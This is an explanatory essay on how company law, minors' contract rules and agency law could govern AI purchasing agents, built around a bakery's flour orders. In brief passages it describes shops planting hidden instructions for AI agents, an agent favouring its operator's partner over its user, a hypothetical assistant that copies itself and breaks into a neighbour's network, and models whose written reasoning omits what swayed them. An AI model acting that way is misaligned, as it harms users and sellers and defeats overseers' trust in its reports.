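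Reading the limits might not have helped. English judges disagreed about whether Ashbury could build a railway, and later about whether Hammersmith could enter into swaps to manage its debts. If appeal judges cannot agree on what a limit means, a contractor or a bank has little chance of predicting how a court will interpret it.

The claim that the doctrine protected owners was half true. Because contracts beyond a company's powers were void, shareholders could escape a bad contract, but customers could also back out of one that benefited the shareholders, as the company that leased to Pullman found. The rule also protected existing creditors at the expense of the newest one.

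Software changes the second premise more than the others. A selling program could easily check a register before every order. But a limit like "ingredients" would still be as open to argument as "general contractors" was in 1875.

### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs*, by the lawyers Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, builds on this possibility by proposing the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It is meant to solve the problem that AI agents copy themselves, work in swarms and disappear. With an ordinary company, a court can identify the people who act for it and ask who appointed them. In the paper's opening example, a home assistant creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up a household's internet connection, and other companies' AIs join in. Three months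 later, nobody can establish which of them broke into a neighbouring network.

The A-corp would use digital keys, rather than the identity of whoever acted, to determine whether an act is the company's. The owners would register the company and disclose their identity. An AI manager would receive a private key, a secret code for making digital signatures, and anyone could check those signatures against a matching public key in the register. The manager could then issue tokens that grant narrower powers. One copy of the assistant might be allowed to inspect the network settings without changing them, while another could spend up to $100. When an agent tried to make a contract, the other side would check the signature and the scope of the token, which would take 100 to 300 milliseconds by the proposal's estimate. The law would treat the act as the company's if it passed this check, but not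 if it lacked a valid certificate.

Suppose the bakery buys through an A-corp and gives its purchasing agent a token for orders of up to £2,000. The £3,000 flour order fails the check, so there is no contract, and a mill that ships the flour without checking cannot sue for the price. The £1,500 mixer and the flour on 90 days' credit both pass, because the token limits only the size of each order. The five £1,800 flour orders also pass, unless someone has added a limit on the running total. The A-corp must pay for every order that passes. It cannot plead that the agent acted ultra vires, because the law would not recognise the agent as separate from the company.

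The proposal therefore keeps the strict limit from *Ashbury* but applies it before the deal is made. The company in *Ashbury* could sign a contract, pay out money for months and then deny that it had ever had the power to sign. An A-corp could rely on its limit only if the token expressed it. This puts the burden of stating the limit on the party that can write it down, much as the 1997 Act does with councils.

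The A-corp also gives no weight to what the outsider knew, whereas *Rolled Steel* and section 40 both do. A certified act is conclusive and, in the proposal's words, "that is the end of the story". An online shop that used hidden text to sell the agent a warranty would therefore be in as good a position as under the tool rule, provided the price was within the token's limit.

If an AI with broad powers misuses them, the first loss falls on the A-corp. The manager that handed out the token has no legal remedy of its own. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect this to make AI managers careful, because an agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. They expect managers to share control only with AIs they trust, and A-corps that choose badly to run out of assets and disappear. But a company that disappears this way leaves creditors unpaid, and they had no part in choosing its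 agents. The incentive to be careful is also weak for an AI that can achieve its goal through a single large transaction.

### A human-controlled parent company

A second design relies on existing company law. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes two companies in a jurisdiction, such as Cyprus or Malta, that allows one company to be the director of another. An AI runs the day-to-day business of the operating company, which can own assets and make contracts. A holding company owns and directs the operating company, and can veto its decisions or shut it down. A human with fiduciary duties controls the holding company, which Brensing describes as bearing ultimate legal liability.

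The operating company's articles would contain something close to an old objects clause, forbidding work on weapons and activities that violate human rights or contradict the UN's development goals. Half of the net profit would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy on AI governance, including possible recognition of artificial entities, and the company would keep the rest. Brensing also proposes quarterly public reports, annual outside audits and tamper-resistant logs of significant decisions. A crime, a security breach or an unexplained departure from the stated purpose would automatically suspend the AI's autonomy. Persistent losses or repeated complaints would trigger a review. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

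European law limits the purpose clause's effect on outsiders. Under Article 9 of Directive 2017/1132, acts by a company's organs generally bind it even if they are outside its objects. A member state may make an exception where the company proves that the other party knew, or could not have been unaware, that the act was outside its objects, but publishing the articles is not sufficient proof. If the AI agreed to make parts for a missile and otherwise had authority to make the contract, an unsuspecting customer could probably enforce it. The clause would still give the holding company a reason to intervene and the auditors a standard to apply. The veto matters more in practice, but only if somebody sees the contract before it binds the company.

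It is less clear who bears the loss from a bad contract than the phrase "ultimate legal liability" suggests, because a parent company does not ordinarily owe its subsidiary's debts. Brensing relies on courts "piercing the corporate veil", which means holding owners liable despite the company's separate existence, where someone uses the structure to evade legal obligations. That would not cover an AI that orders too much flour by honest mistake. A written guarantee from the holding company would protect creditors more reliably, but only up to the value of the holding company's own assets.

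### Thin assets and injured strangers

The most common objection to giving AI systems a legal form is that it creates a liability shield. As Brensing recounts, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued in 2017 that companies would use artificial persons to shift responsibility away from themselves. Similar fears helped to defeat a proposal in the European Parliament that year for "electronic persons". Scholars were already debating whether US law permits something close to this. Shawn Bayern had shown that the rules for forming limited liability companies do not expressly require a human to be in charge. Lynn LoPucki replied that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility and break the law.

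*How to Count AIs* starts from limited liability, so the owners of an A-corp would normally lose no more than they had put into it. If the bakery's A-corp holds £5,000 and its agent orders £9,000 of flour, the suppliers are £4,000 short, before counting any flour they can take back. Under the proposal, courts could reach the owners' personal assets if the A-corp had too little capital, if the owners mixed its money with their own, or if it concealed a fraud. Humans who instructed the wrongdoing, or who negligently built a harmful system, would also remain liable. If these measures proved inadequate, *How to Count AIs* would consider unlimited liability.

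They defend the cap partly as an incentive to register, and partly by arguing that making owners pay does not deter harm they could not have prevented. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because an owner who cannot predict what an agent will do can still decide how much money to leave in the company, or whether to insure it. Someone also has to bear the loss even where deterrence is impossible, and the victim usually had less control over the agent than the owner did.

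An A-corp's lack of assets matters most to people who never chose to deal with it, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle that an AI was driving. A large supplier can protect itself by checking the company's finances and refusing credit. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that private choice fails in cases like the pedestrian's, and also where both sides prefer secrecy. They would eventually make registration compulsory for AIs that take actions affecting the public. Businesses would have to check an AI agent's credentials before dealing with it, and might share its liability if they didn't. Registration would help the pedestrian identify whom to sue, but it would not ensure that the company could pay.

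### Personhood and human officeholders

Some American states have legislated against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a provision that also covers animals and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. These laws would not obviously prevent either proposal, because in both the legal person is a company and the AI only operates it. A court might still treat an A-corp as a form of AI personhood, since its designers want the law to act on AIs directly. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, House Bill 469, was aimed more directly at such companies and proposed to bar AI systems from serving as directors or officers. Ordinary company law can also be an obstacle. *How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware requires directors to be natural persons.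 Wyoming and Tennessee, however, already recognise organisations partly governed by software.

Shruti Rajagopalan thinks personhood is the wrong place to look for a solution. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years artificial persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". Examples include the Roman *universitas* (an association with its own legal identity), the modern corporation, the Hindu idol, the Islamic endowment known as a *waqf*, and the river. New Zealand's Whanganui River, a legal person since 2017, acts through two human guardians. AI agents, by contrast, act effectively in the world but have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human holds the responsible position.

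The argument is strongest when nobody knows who built or deployed an agent. Rajagopalan tests five kinds of liability, from agency law to strict liability, and finds that each fails then because there is nobody to hold responsible. Calling the agent a person would give a claimant a defendant to name, but no representative, no assets and no way to stop the activity.

An A-corp is better equipped, with a registered human owner, property that a court can seize and a token that can be revoked. But a shareholder, unlike an officeholder, usually has no duty to supervise the company or explain its decisions, and could own an A-corp for years without learning what its agents do. Brensing's structure meets the objection more directly, because a human with legal duties controls the holding company and can switch the AI off. It is unclear how much that person would supervise, particularly if one person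 controlled hundreds of such companies.

Rajagopalan's alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifecycle traceability and suspension. Several of these resemble the A-corp's register and tokens, but they don't require the AI, or a company that it runs, to become a new kind of legal person. The important addition is financial responsibility. Haulage firms in the United States must show that they can pay for the accidents they cause, usually through insurance, before they may operate. A similar rule for AI agents would give the injured pedestrian someone to collect from, even if the operator couldn't pay.

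A register and compulsory insurance don't cover an agent that someone deploys anonymously and never registers. To limit such agents, the A-corp proposal relies on the businesses they would deal with. It would exclude unregistered agents from the legitimate financial system. According to the proposal, they would also have trouble buying computing power, because a seller would have no enforceable contract with them.

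## Limited capacity: how the law treats contracts made by minors

A minor can own property and sue, but has only a limited power to take on debts, so shopkeepers who sell to teenagers have long risked making contracts they cannot enforce. The law has therefore had to settle which of a minor's purchases are binding, who may approve the others, and what happens to the goods if nobody does.

### The common-law rule

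In American law a minor's contract is generally voidable, meaning it takes effect but the minor may cancel it. Section 14 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, applies this rule until the day before a person's eighteenth birthday. According to RVCC's *Chapter 8*, part of an American college textbook, the minor may cancel until a reasonable time after coming of age, but an adult on the other side cannot cancel. The justification is that minors have immature judgement and don't bargain with adults as equals.

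Lawyers often describe the English rule in the same way. In *Transactions of Minors in English and German Law*, Brunold (2022) argues that an English minor's contract is really valid but unenforceable against the minor. In *Godley v Perry* (1960), a six-year-old bought a plastic catapult for sixpence and lost an eye when it snapped. He could hold the seller liable because the catapult fell short of the quality the law requires of goods sold. If he had bought it on credit, the seller could not have sued him for the sixpence.

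An English minor who has paid under a contract cannot get the money back merely because of his age. In *Pearce v Brain* (1929), a boy swapped his motorbike for a car, which broke down after 70 miles because of a defect it already had. He could not recover the motorbike because he had received something in return.

Both systems make an exception for necessaries. Under section 3 of the UK's Sale of Goods Act 1979, these are goods that suit the minor's "condition in life" and actual requirements at the time of sale and delivery. The minor must pay a reasonable price for them, which may be less than the agreed price. In *Nash v Inman* (1908), a Savile Row tailor sold a Cambridge student clothes that included eleven fancy waistcoats. The waistcoats suited the student's way of life, but he already had enough clothes, so he did not have to pay. The seller has to prove that the minor needed the goods,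 even if the seller had no way of knowing what the minor already owned.

A programmer could turn this exception into a default list of safe purchases, such as a household's usual groceries, that an AI agent may make without asking. The list needs quantities as well as products, as the waistcoats and the bakery's five £1,800 flour orders show. Unlike the tailor, the agent works for the buyer, so it can check the stockroom before ordering.

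A contract for work or training also binds a minor if it is, on the whole, for the minor's benefit. In *De Francesco v Barnum* (1890), two girls had promised a ballet teacher that only he would manage them for seven years. He found them hardly any work, and he sued when they performed for other managers. The court refused to enforce the agreement because it was not for the girls' benefit. English judges are used to weighing a whole bargain this way, but a programmer would find the test hard to put into code.

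### Returning the goods

If a minor refuses to pay for goods, section 3 of the *Minors' Contracts Act 1987* lets an English court order the minor to hand over property acquired under the contract, "or any property representing it", if that is just and equitable. A minor who had swapped an unpaid-for guitar for a camera might have to give up the camera. Brunold found no case in which a court had used the section.

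The other party may get nothing even if the minor lied about their age. In *R Leslie Ltd v Sheill* (1914), a minor borrowed from moneylenders by pretending to be an adult. The court refused to award damages for the fraud because this would have indirectly enforced his promise to repay.

American courts disagree about how much a minor must give back when cancelling a contract. On the traditional view, the minor returns whatever is left and receives a full refund. In *Dodson v. Shrader* (1992), a sixteen-year-old paid $4,900 for a used pickup truck, kept driving it after a mechanic suspected a burnt valve, and asked for all his money back when the engine failed. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that the seller could deduct an amount for the truck's use and loss of value if the bargain had been fair.

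If lawmakers let users cancel purchases made by their AI agents, the law would need a deduction of this kind. The deduction would often have to equal the whole price, because much of what an AI agent buys, such as a hotel night or an hour of computing time, cannot be returned once used.

### Germany's finer divisions

Instead of a general right to cancel, the German Civil Code has a series of narrower rules in sections 104 to 113. A child under seven cannot make a contract. A minor aged seven to seventeen has limited capacity and usually needs a parent's consent.

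Section 107 makes an exception for acts that bring the minor "merely a legal benefit". A ten-year-old may accept a bicycle as a gift without consent, but may not buy one worth €500 for €50, because a purchase creates a duty to pay. The test doesn't depend on economic value, which makes it easy to apply. An AI agent could likewise have standing permission to accept anything that costs its user nothing and imposes no duties. This permission would usually not cover free apps or social media accounts. Brunold points out that these normally require users to grant rights over their personal data in exchange, so a German minor needs consent for them too.

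#### Contracts that wait for an answer

A purchase that a minor makes without consent has no effect until a parent approves it. Under section 108, the seller may ask the parent to decide. The parent must then answer the seller directly within two weeks, and silence counts as refusal. Asking also cancels any earlier answer that the parent gave only to the child. Until the parent approves, section 109 lets the seller withdraw. If he knew that he was dealing with a minor, he may withdraw only if the child falsely claimed to have consent and he believed it.

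For an AI agent, this suggests an approval queue with a deadline. The bakery's hold on orders above £2,000 stops working once an order has left its system. Under a rule like section 108, the £3,000 flour order could reach the mill without binding anyone. The mill would ask the bakery to approve it, and the order would lapse if the bakery didn't answer in time. Two weeks is a long time to keep flour aside, so a modern version might allow an hour. The requirement to answer the seller directly is also worth copying, because an agent that has misread its instructions may misreport the approval too.

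Under section 111, a one-sided act by a minor, such as giving notice to end a contract, has no effect if the minor lacked consent beforehand. Otherwise, a landlord might have to wait two weeks to learn whether a minor's tenancy has ended. Even if the parents did consent, the landlord may promptly reject the notice if the minor doesn't produce their consent in writing and the parents haven't told him of it. An AI agent could similarly have to show a signed credential before cancelling insurance or closing an account.

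The German rules can leave an honest seller without a valid contract. Brunold gives the example of parents who tell a bicycle shop that their child may buy a bicycle, but tell only the child that it may cost no more than €300. A sale above that price is invalid even if the shop did not know about the limit, although some scholars would protect the shop. Under the same approach, a private £2,000 limit in the bakery example would defeat the mill's claim.

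#### Pocket money

Section 110 covers pocket money. A purchase made without specific consent is valid from the outset once the minor has paid for it with money that a parent provided for that purpose or for the minor to spend freely. Until then the minor owes nothing. Verbraucherzentrale's *Der Taschengeldparagraf* (2023), a worksheet from a German consumer-advice organisation, gives the example of a sixteen-year-old who wants a two-year magazine subscription at €3.85 a month. Section 110 does not apply, even if he can afford every issue, because he cannot pay for a recurring service all at once. EVZ's *Contracts with minors*, from the European Consumer Centre in Germany, includes a template letter for parents whose child has signed up for an online subscription.

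The equivalent for an AI agent is a prepaid budget. If the bakery loads £2,000 onto a card and the agent has no other way to pay, the £3,000 order fails. The order for flour on 90 days' credit also fails if the system refuses credit. The agent can still buy the £1,500 mixer unless the card is restricted to ingredients. Of the five flour orders, the first succeeds and the rest fail.

A budget alone does not settle which purchases a child may make. In 1999 a court in Freiburg, Germany, held that a child's purchase of a toy gun was invalid because the parents generally disapproved of such toys, although they had placed no express restriction on the pocket money. That rule protects the parents' wishes, but no shop could know about them. Anyone who borrows section 110 for AI agents would do better to leave out the Freiburg rule and count only the restrictions that the payment system enforces.

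The other decision, from 1910, concerned a minor who had bought a winning lottery ticket with pocket money. A minor may spend such winnings only if they still fall within what the parents originally allowed. The same question arises when an AI agent turns a £100 trading budget into £10,000. The agent's designer can settle it in advance by having any profit moved back to the user's account.

#### Work and business

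Under section 113, a parent who lets a minor take a job also gives the minor full capacity for contracts connected with that kind of job, such as accepting it, performing it or resigning. Permission for one job normally covers others of the same kind, and the parent may withdraw or narrow it. Section 112 lets a minor run a business with full capacity for the contracts it involves, but the family court must approve both the permission and its withdrawal. Some acts, such as borrowing, still need the court's separate approval. Brunold thinks the restriction on borrowing makes it very hard for a minor to run a substantial business.

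The bakery could widen its agent's powers in similar stages. At first the owner would approve every order. Later the agent could reorder familiar ingredients by itself, and eventually it could manage all purchasing, but it could never borrow money. Deciding when to move to the next stage is difficult. Age eighteen is a crude measure of maturity, but it is easy to verify, and a person who reaches it does not become a minor again. An AI agent, however, may behave differently after its supplier replaces the underlying model. The bakery should therefore grant each power to a tested version of the agent, and go back a stage when the version changes.

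### A rule that protects the wrong party

The law limits minors' capacity to make contracts in order to protect the minors themselves, such as a sixteen-year-old who foolishly buys a drum kit. An AI agent that makes the same purchase has nothing to lose. Its user has to pay, and the user is usually an adult with full capacity who chose to delegate.

The analogy is stronger where the seller exploits the agent's weaknesses. The law protects minors partly because adults may take advantage of them, as the tailor's salesman tried to do with the student. A shop that hides instructions for AI agents on its website takes similar advantage. But that argument supports a rule against exploitation, which would not cover the ordinary mill that received the £3,000 order, because the mill did not exploit anyone.

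Minors can also act for other people, and then their own incapacity hardly matters. Under section 165 of the German Code, an agent's limited capacity does not affect agreements the agent makes for the principal. In an example from Saarland University lecture slides, seven-year-old Hans buys gummy bears for his father and needs no protection, because his father is the buyer. American law takes the same approach under section 3.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, as with the teenage shop assistant who sells guitars.

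Even if a court classed an AI agent as a kind of minor, the bakery would still have to pay for whatever the agent was authorised to order, because limited capacity would only release the agent from its own debts, and it has none. If Hans bought far more than his father had allowed, the seller might recover from neither of them. The father could refuse the purchase, and section 179 of the Code generally protects a minor from liability for acting as an agent without authority, unless a parent had agreed to his acting as an agent.

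One German rule does protect a person from debts that someone else created. Parents can make contracts in their child's name, sometimes without the child knowing. Section 1629a limits what the child owes under such contracts to the assets the child has on turning eighteen. According to the Saarland slides, the limit also covers the child's own contracts if the parents approved them, but not those that served only the child's personal needs.

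A young adult who faces debts that a parent ran up is in much the same position as someone whose AI agent has overspent. The law could therefore limit the total that a consumer can owe for an agent's unauthorised purchases. The comparison is weakened by the fact that users, unlike children, choose who acts for them and can often restrict what it does. A cap would be easiest to justify for consumers whose agent came with no usable spending control.

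### What a right to cancel is worth

Suppose the law let users cancel their AI agents' purchases, as American minors can cancel their own. An agent buys an item for £100, and its market value then moves to £120 or £80 with equal probability. A user bound by the purchase gains or loses £20, so the average gain is zero. A user who can cancel keeps the item if it is worth £120 and returns it if it is worth £80. That user gains £20 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, for an average gain of £10. The seller is £10 worse off on average because users return only the items that have fallen in value.

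In finance, a right to choose after the price has moved is called an option, and buyers normally pay for one. A seller who gives it away will try to recover the cost, but raising the price is a poor way to do so. At £110, the user still keeps the item when it is worth £120, so the user's average gain is half of £10, or £5. That gain disappears only at a price of £120, when nobody has a reason to buy. A separate, non-refundable fee of £10 would cover the seller's loss, but careful users would then be paying for other people's right to change their minds.

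Few sixteen-year-olds track a guitar's resale value to decide whether to cancel the purchase. Software could easily do this for a thousand purchases and cancel every one that had lost value. If all thousand had lost £10 each, the cancellations would transfer £10,000 from sellers to the user. Restricting cancellation to purchases that really exceeded the user's instructions would help, if someone could prove what the instructions were. But a user could write an instruction such as "buy only if it is good value" and invoke it whenever the price fell.

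The option is worth less under the other minors' rules than under the American one. In England it mostly disappears on payment, and an AI agent often pays within seconds of ordering. In Germany a purchase with pocket money becomes final once the minor has paid in full, and a seller can force a decision on any pending contract. A short deadline lowers the option's value because prices have less time to move. If the value of the £100 item can rise or fall by only £4 before the deadline, the option is worth £2.

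Section 109 reduces the problem further by letting both sides withdraw if the seller did not know the buyer's age. Under a literal copy of this rule for AI agents, a seller who knew that the buyer was an AI agent would lose the right to withdraw. Sellers would then have a reason to turn away agents that identify themselves.

American law on child performers addresses, before work begins, the uncertainty over whether a contract will bind the minor. LawShelf's *Contracts of Minors* describes how a New York court can approve such a contract in advance, so that a studio can rely on it. For an ordinary purchase by an AI agent, a court hearing would cost more than the goods, but a user's signed approval of a particular order could give the seller the same assurance.

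### Children's in-app purchases

Children were spending their parents' money through software years before AI agents could. In January 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, announced a settlement with Apple over purchases inside children's games. After a parent entered a password, a child could keep buying for fifteen minutes without entering it again, and Apple had not made this clear. One parent reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game *Tap Pet Hotel*. Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million.

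Google settled a similar case that September for at least $19 million. Once someone had entered a password, its system allowed further purchases for thirty minutes without requiring it again. Amazon, which at first required no password for in-app purchases, contested the FTC's claim, and a federal judge in Seattle ruled against it in April 2016. Its 2017 refund programme covered more than $70 million in charges.

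The FTC relied on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair business practices, rather than on the children's lack of capacity. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The unfair practice was billing account holders without their express, informed consent. The settlements required Apple and Google to obtain that consent. Account holders could approve future charges in advance, but the companies had to let them withdraw that approval at any time.

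Some parents tried to use the law on minors' contracts in a class action against Apple, arguing that each purchase was a separate contract with a child and could therefore be cancelled. Apple replied that the only contract was with the parent who had accepted its terms. In 2012 a federal judge in California allowed the parents' claim to proceed, but the case settled the next year, before the court decided who was right. Apple's argument resembles the tool rule, because it treats whatever happens on the account as the account holder's own act.

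In the terms used for AI agents, the child had permission without authority. The FTC changed the permission and put the duty on the company that controlled the payment button. This avoids most of the trouble with a right to cancel, because a company can add a confirmation step once for millions of users, and nobody needs to investigate what each parent told each child.

The approach is harder to apply when an AI agent is supposed to buy things unattended. An agent that asks its user to confirm every purchase is of little use. Advance consent is more practical, but the user must understand what it covers. Someone who ticks a box marked "allow purchases" may expect a £40 grocery order and not a £900 sofa. An amount limit, a list of shops and an end date would make the consent more informed, and the payment system could enforce all three.

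### Partial legal capacity

Two German scholars would give software its own limited legal status. In *Digital Personhood?* (2018), Gunther Teubner proposes letting autonomous software act as a legal agent and make contracts for its user. The user would be liable for the software's wrongful decisions, much as an employer is liable for an assistant's. Jan-Erik Schirmer's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Personality* (2020) uses the German concept of *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. An entity with this status is a legal subject only for particular functions, which for an AI agent would be those it performs as its owner's servant.

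A minor's limited capacity differs from partial capacity for an AI agent. A minor is a full legal person with all the ordinary rights, but cannot use some of them alone. A German baby, for example, can own a house but cannot sell it. An AI agent with partial capacity would have the power to act but few or no rights of its own, so it could sell its user's house but not own one.

This approach is attractive in practice because agency law would apply, so the bakery could argue that the £3,000 flour order exceeded the software's authority. Section 165 alone would not make agency law apply, because it covers only agents with at least limited capacity. Under the Code, a child under seven cannot make a declaration of their own. Such a child can still carry a parent's message to a shop, but an AI agent that chooses the supplier, the quantity and the price does more than carry messages.

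Schirmer's examples suggest that the law does recognise positions between person and thing. German law lets an unborn child inherit, provided that it is later born alive, although it does not yet have a person's general rights. Critics object that the law allows no such halfway position. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) quotes a New York judge who held in a 2015 case about chimpanzees that personhood is "all-or-nothing". The paper also predicts that if the law continues to treat some future AI systems as objects, as it does now, rulings will become increasingly contradictory.

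Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, lists a more modest option of giving AI systems "agency status" for limited purposes such as trading or logistics. They could act on behalf of humans but never in their own name, and a human or company would remain liable. Chesterman thinks states should not currently give AI systems legal personality. He thinks existing law on electronic contracts already lets software take part in commerce without it.

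Partial capacity also leaves the mill with nobody worth suing over an unauthorised order, because the software still owns nothing.

### The slave's fund

Ugo Pagallo, in *The Laws of Robots* (2013), looks to Roman law for a source of payment. A Roman slave could not own property, but a master could let the slave manage a fund called the *peculium* and trade with it. Someone who dealt with the slave could sue the master, normally only up to the value of the fund. The master was liable for the whole transaction if he had ordered it, and up to the amount of his profit if he had merely profited from it. Chesterman reports that Pagallo compares the arrangement to a "proto-limited liability company".

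A bakery could similarly set aside £4,000 to back its purchasing agent's orders. If the agent ordered £9,000 of flour without authority, the mill could claim the £4,000 but not the bakery's oven or other savings. If the bakery had used all the flour, it would have to pay for the benefit it received. If the owner had approved the order, the limit would not apply.

The Roman fund was often smaller than it looked because the master could first deduct whatever the slave owed him. If a fund held 4,000 coins and the slave owed his master 1,000, other creditors could reach only 3,000. A modern version would need to prevent the user from withdrawing money, or claiming it as a debt, just before the suppliers asked for payment.

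Chesterman objects that laws about slavery are "not the strongest case to be made" for such a structure, and that legislatures can already create limited funds without them. He also warns against letting manufacturers direct injured people to a machine that owns nothing. A compulsory minimum would partly address this concern, but any fixed sum can be too small. Five suppliers with claims of £1,800 each would exhaust the bakery's £4,000 and still be owed £5,000.

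In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) points to Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts, which have separate assets and tax identities without being legal persons. Claimants can reach those assets, in the British case by suing the manager or trustee. Hernandez Delgado suggests that an AI agent could have a similar pool, made up of its revenue or a deposit against its computing costs, and that a regulator could require approval before anyone deployed the agent. These examples show that money can be set aside for creditors without making its holder a legal person. They give less support to leaving decisions to software, because a unit trust has a licensed manager and a trustee who owe legal duties.

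A supplier could ask to see the balance before shipping, but several mills might then rely on the same £4,000. To prevent this, the fund would have to reserve the price of each order as it came in, as with the bakery's daily ceiling. Each supplier could then rely on money set aside for its own order, much as a German shopkeeper can rely on a child's full payment from pocket money.

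## Actual authority: what the agent was really allowed to do

A £4,000 fund caps what the mill can collect, but it does not determine whether the bakery's purchasing agent was allowed to place the order. For a human buyer, that depends on actual authority, which concerns only the dealings between principal and agent. Apparent authority concerns what the mill could reasonably believe about the buyer's powers.

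### The reasonable-belief test

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), actual authority depends on whether the agent reasonably believes, when acting, that the principal wants the act done. That belief must fit the principal's "manifestations", meaning the principal's words and conduct. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* tells students to check both that the belief is reasonable and that it comes from the principal. A buyer who orders a mixer because a salesman assured him that the owner wanted one lacks actual authority, since his belief came from the salesman. If the owner tells the buyer to "get some flour in" and he orders a year's supply, he also lacks authority for that order because he could not reasonably believe the owner wanted so much.

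A principal's conduct can widen an agent's authority. If the owner has paid for paper cake cases every month without complaint, the buyer can reasonably conclude that they count as ingredients.

Authority also depends on what the agent has learned by the time it acts. If the bakery loses its largest customer at noon and the buyer, who hasn't heard, orders the usual flour at 12:05, the order is still authorised. With an AI agent, the log can show exactly when the news arrived. But an AI agent may also receive a limit and later stop following it. Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that models follow instructions less reliably as an interaction gets longer. A human buyer who forgot the £2,000 limit would still have no authority to exceed it, because forgetting it gives the buyer no reason to believe the owner has dropped it.

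Authority is express where the principal spelled it out and implied where the agent has to infer it. Open Casebook uses the example of asking someone to repair your brakes. You wouldn't expect to give separate permission to use a half-inch socket. The request probably also includes ordering the parts, but it doesn't include opening a laboratory to develop better brakes.

Implied authority can commit principals to terms they never saw. In *Dye v. Tamko Building Products* (2018), homeowners hired roofers, who ordered and opened packs of shingles with the manufacturer's terms on the wrapping. A US appeals court held that authority to buy and install the shingles included authority to accept those terms. The court cited the Restatement's comment on necessary and incidental acts, according to the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018). An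 AI agent told to buy flour would have to accept a wholesaler's standard terms at the checkout. It would be much harder to infer permission to tick a box for an annual membership the purchase didn't require.

### An ambiguous order for sugar

Instructions often have more than one sensible reading. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to a firm in Mauritius ordering 500 tons of sugar up to a maximum price. He added that fifty tons more or less did not matter if it helped the firm get a suitable ship. The firm could find only about 400 tons at that price, and sent it. Livingston refused the sugar, saying he had ordered a single cargo of roughly 500 tons. The firm had read the order as allowing it to send the sugar in more than one ship, starting with what it could get.

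The House of Lords ruled for the firm. The letter could reasonably be read either way, and a principal who writes an ambiguous order cannot disown an agent who honestly follows one of those readings.

That rule made most sense when a question to Liverpool took weeks to answer. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the Court of Appeal observed that an agent who can see that an instruction is ambiguous may have to ask for clarification, now that asking is easy. An AI agent can message its user in a second, so a court applying these cases would probably leave it much less room to guess than the firm in Mauritius had.

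### The mixer and the five flour orders

The £1,500 mixer plainly breaks the instruction to buy ingredients. With baking paper, *Ireland* might protect the buyer.

The mixer case becomes harder if the agent can read the owner's email and finds a message telling the accountant that the bakery needs a new mixer before Christmas. The message shows what the owner wants, but the owner didn't send it to the agent or ask it to act on it, and may well want to choose the machine in person. Giving an agent access to a mailbox does not turn every message in it into an instruction. The answer might change if the owner had told the agent to work out from the emails what the bakery needed.

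The test applies at the time of each act, so each of the five £1,800 flour orders has to be assessed separately. Suppose the bakery uses £1,500 of flour a week. The first order is ordinary. When the agent places the second, it already has more than a week's flour on the way, and the fifth brings the total to six weeks' supply. The agent exceeds its authority at some point, probably early, though the test doesn't identify the exact order. A new wholesale contract would change that point only if the owner had told the agent about it.

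The £2,000 limit also has a purpose, presumably to let the owner see large purchases first. A human buyer who split one £9,000 purchase into five would know he was defeating that purpose, so he could hardly claim to believe that the owner wanted him to split it.

### Incomplete instructions

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare implied authority with how AI researchers handle the problem of incomplete objective specification. A person gives a system a goal but leaves out many things that matter, and the system may damage them while pursuing the goal. Developers try to fill the gaps through value alignment, which means training models to act in line with human values.

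For example, a principal might ask an agent to send a document by overnight mail, with a limit of $100 and a deadline of 10 a.m. If the principal names no courier, the agent may choose one. Paying UPS $95 when the Postal Service charged $75 would probably be reasonable if the post had been unreliable lately. An agent who paid $150 might have to cover the extra $50.

Comparing alignment training with actual authority is useful, but the two fill gaps in instructions from different sources. Alignment training gives a model general habits, such as being helpful, honest and harmless, that it applies to every user. Actual authority depends on what a particular principal conveyed to the agent. A model cannot infer from its general habits whether a particular bakery has room to store six weeks of flour. Circumstances can also change what the principal would want. Riedl and Desai point out that "get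 the best price" gives an agent little help with buying eggs during a bird flu outbreak, when it must either pay far more than usual or buy none.

They also think computer scientists have neglected loyalty and third parties. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450. The agent picks the $450 offer because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the limit, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. He would probably also lack actual authority, since he could not reasonably believe that his principal wanted to pay $25 more for someone else's benefit.

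A third party, such as a seller, needs to know whom an agent acts for before deciding whether to do business. The seller may not know this even if the model follows its user's wishes perfectly.

### Whose understanding counts

The legal test for actual authority starts from what the agent believed. For software, a court could look instead at the reasons in the model's output, what the user privately meant, or how a reasonable person would have read the instruction.

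A model's stated reasons, such as a log entry reading "the owner will be happy with this", are weak evidence of why it acted. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but Cheong and colleagues cite experiments in which this text left out what had influenced the answer. In one, the position of the correct option in earlier examples swayed the models, which then gave plausible explanations that never mentioned it.

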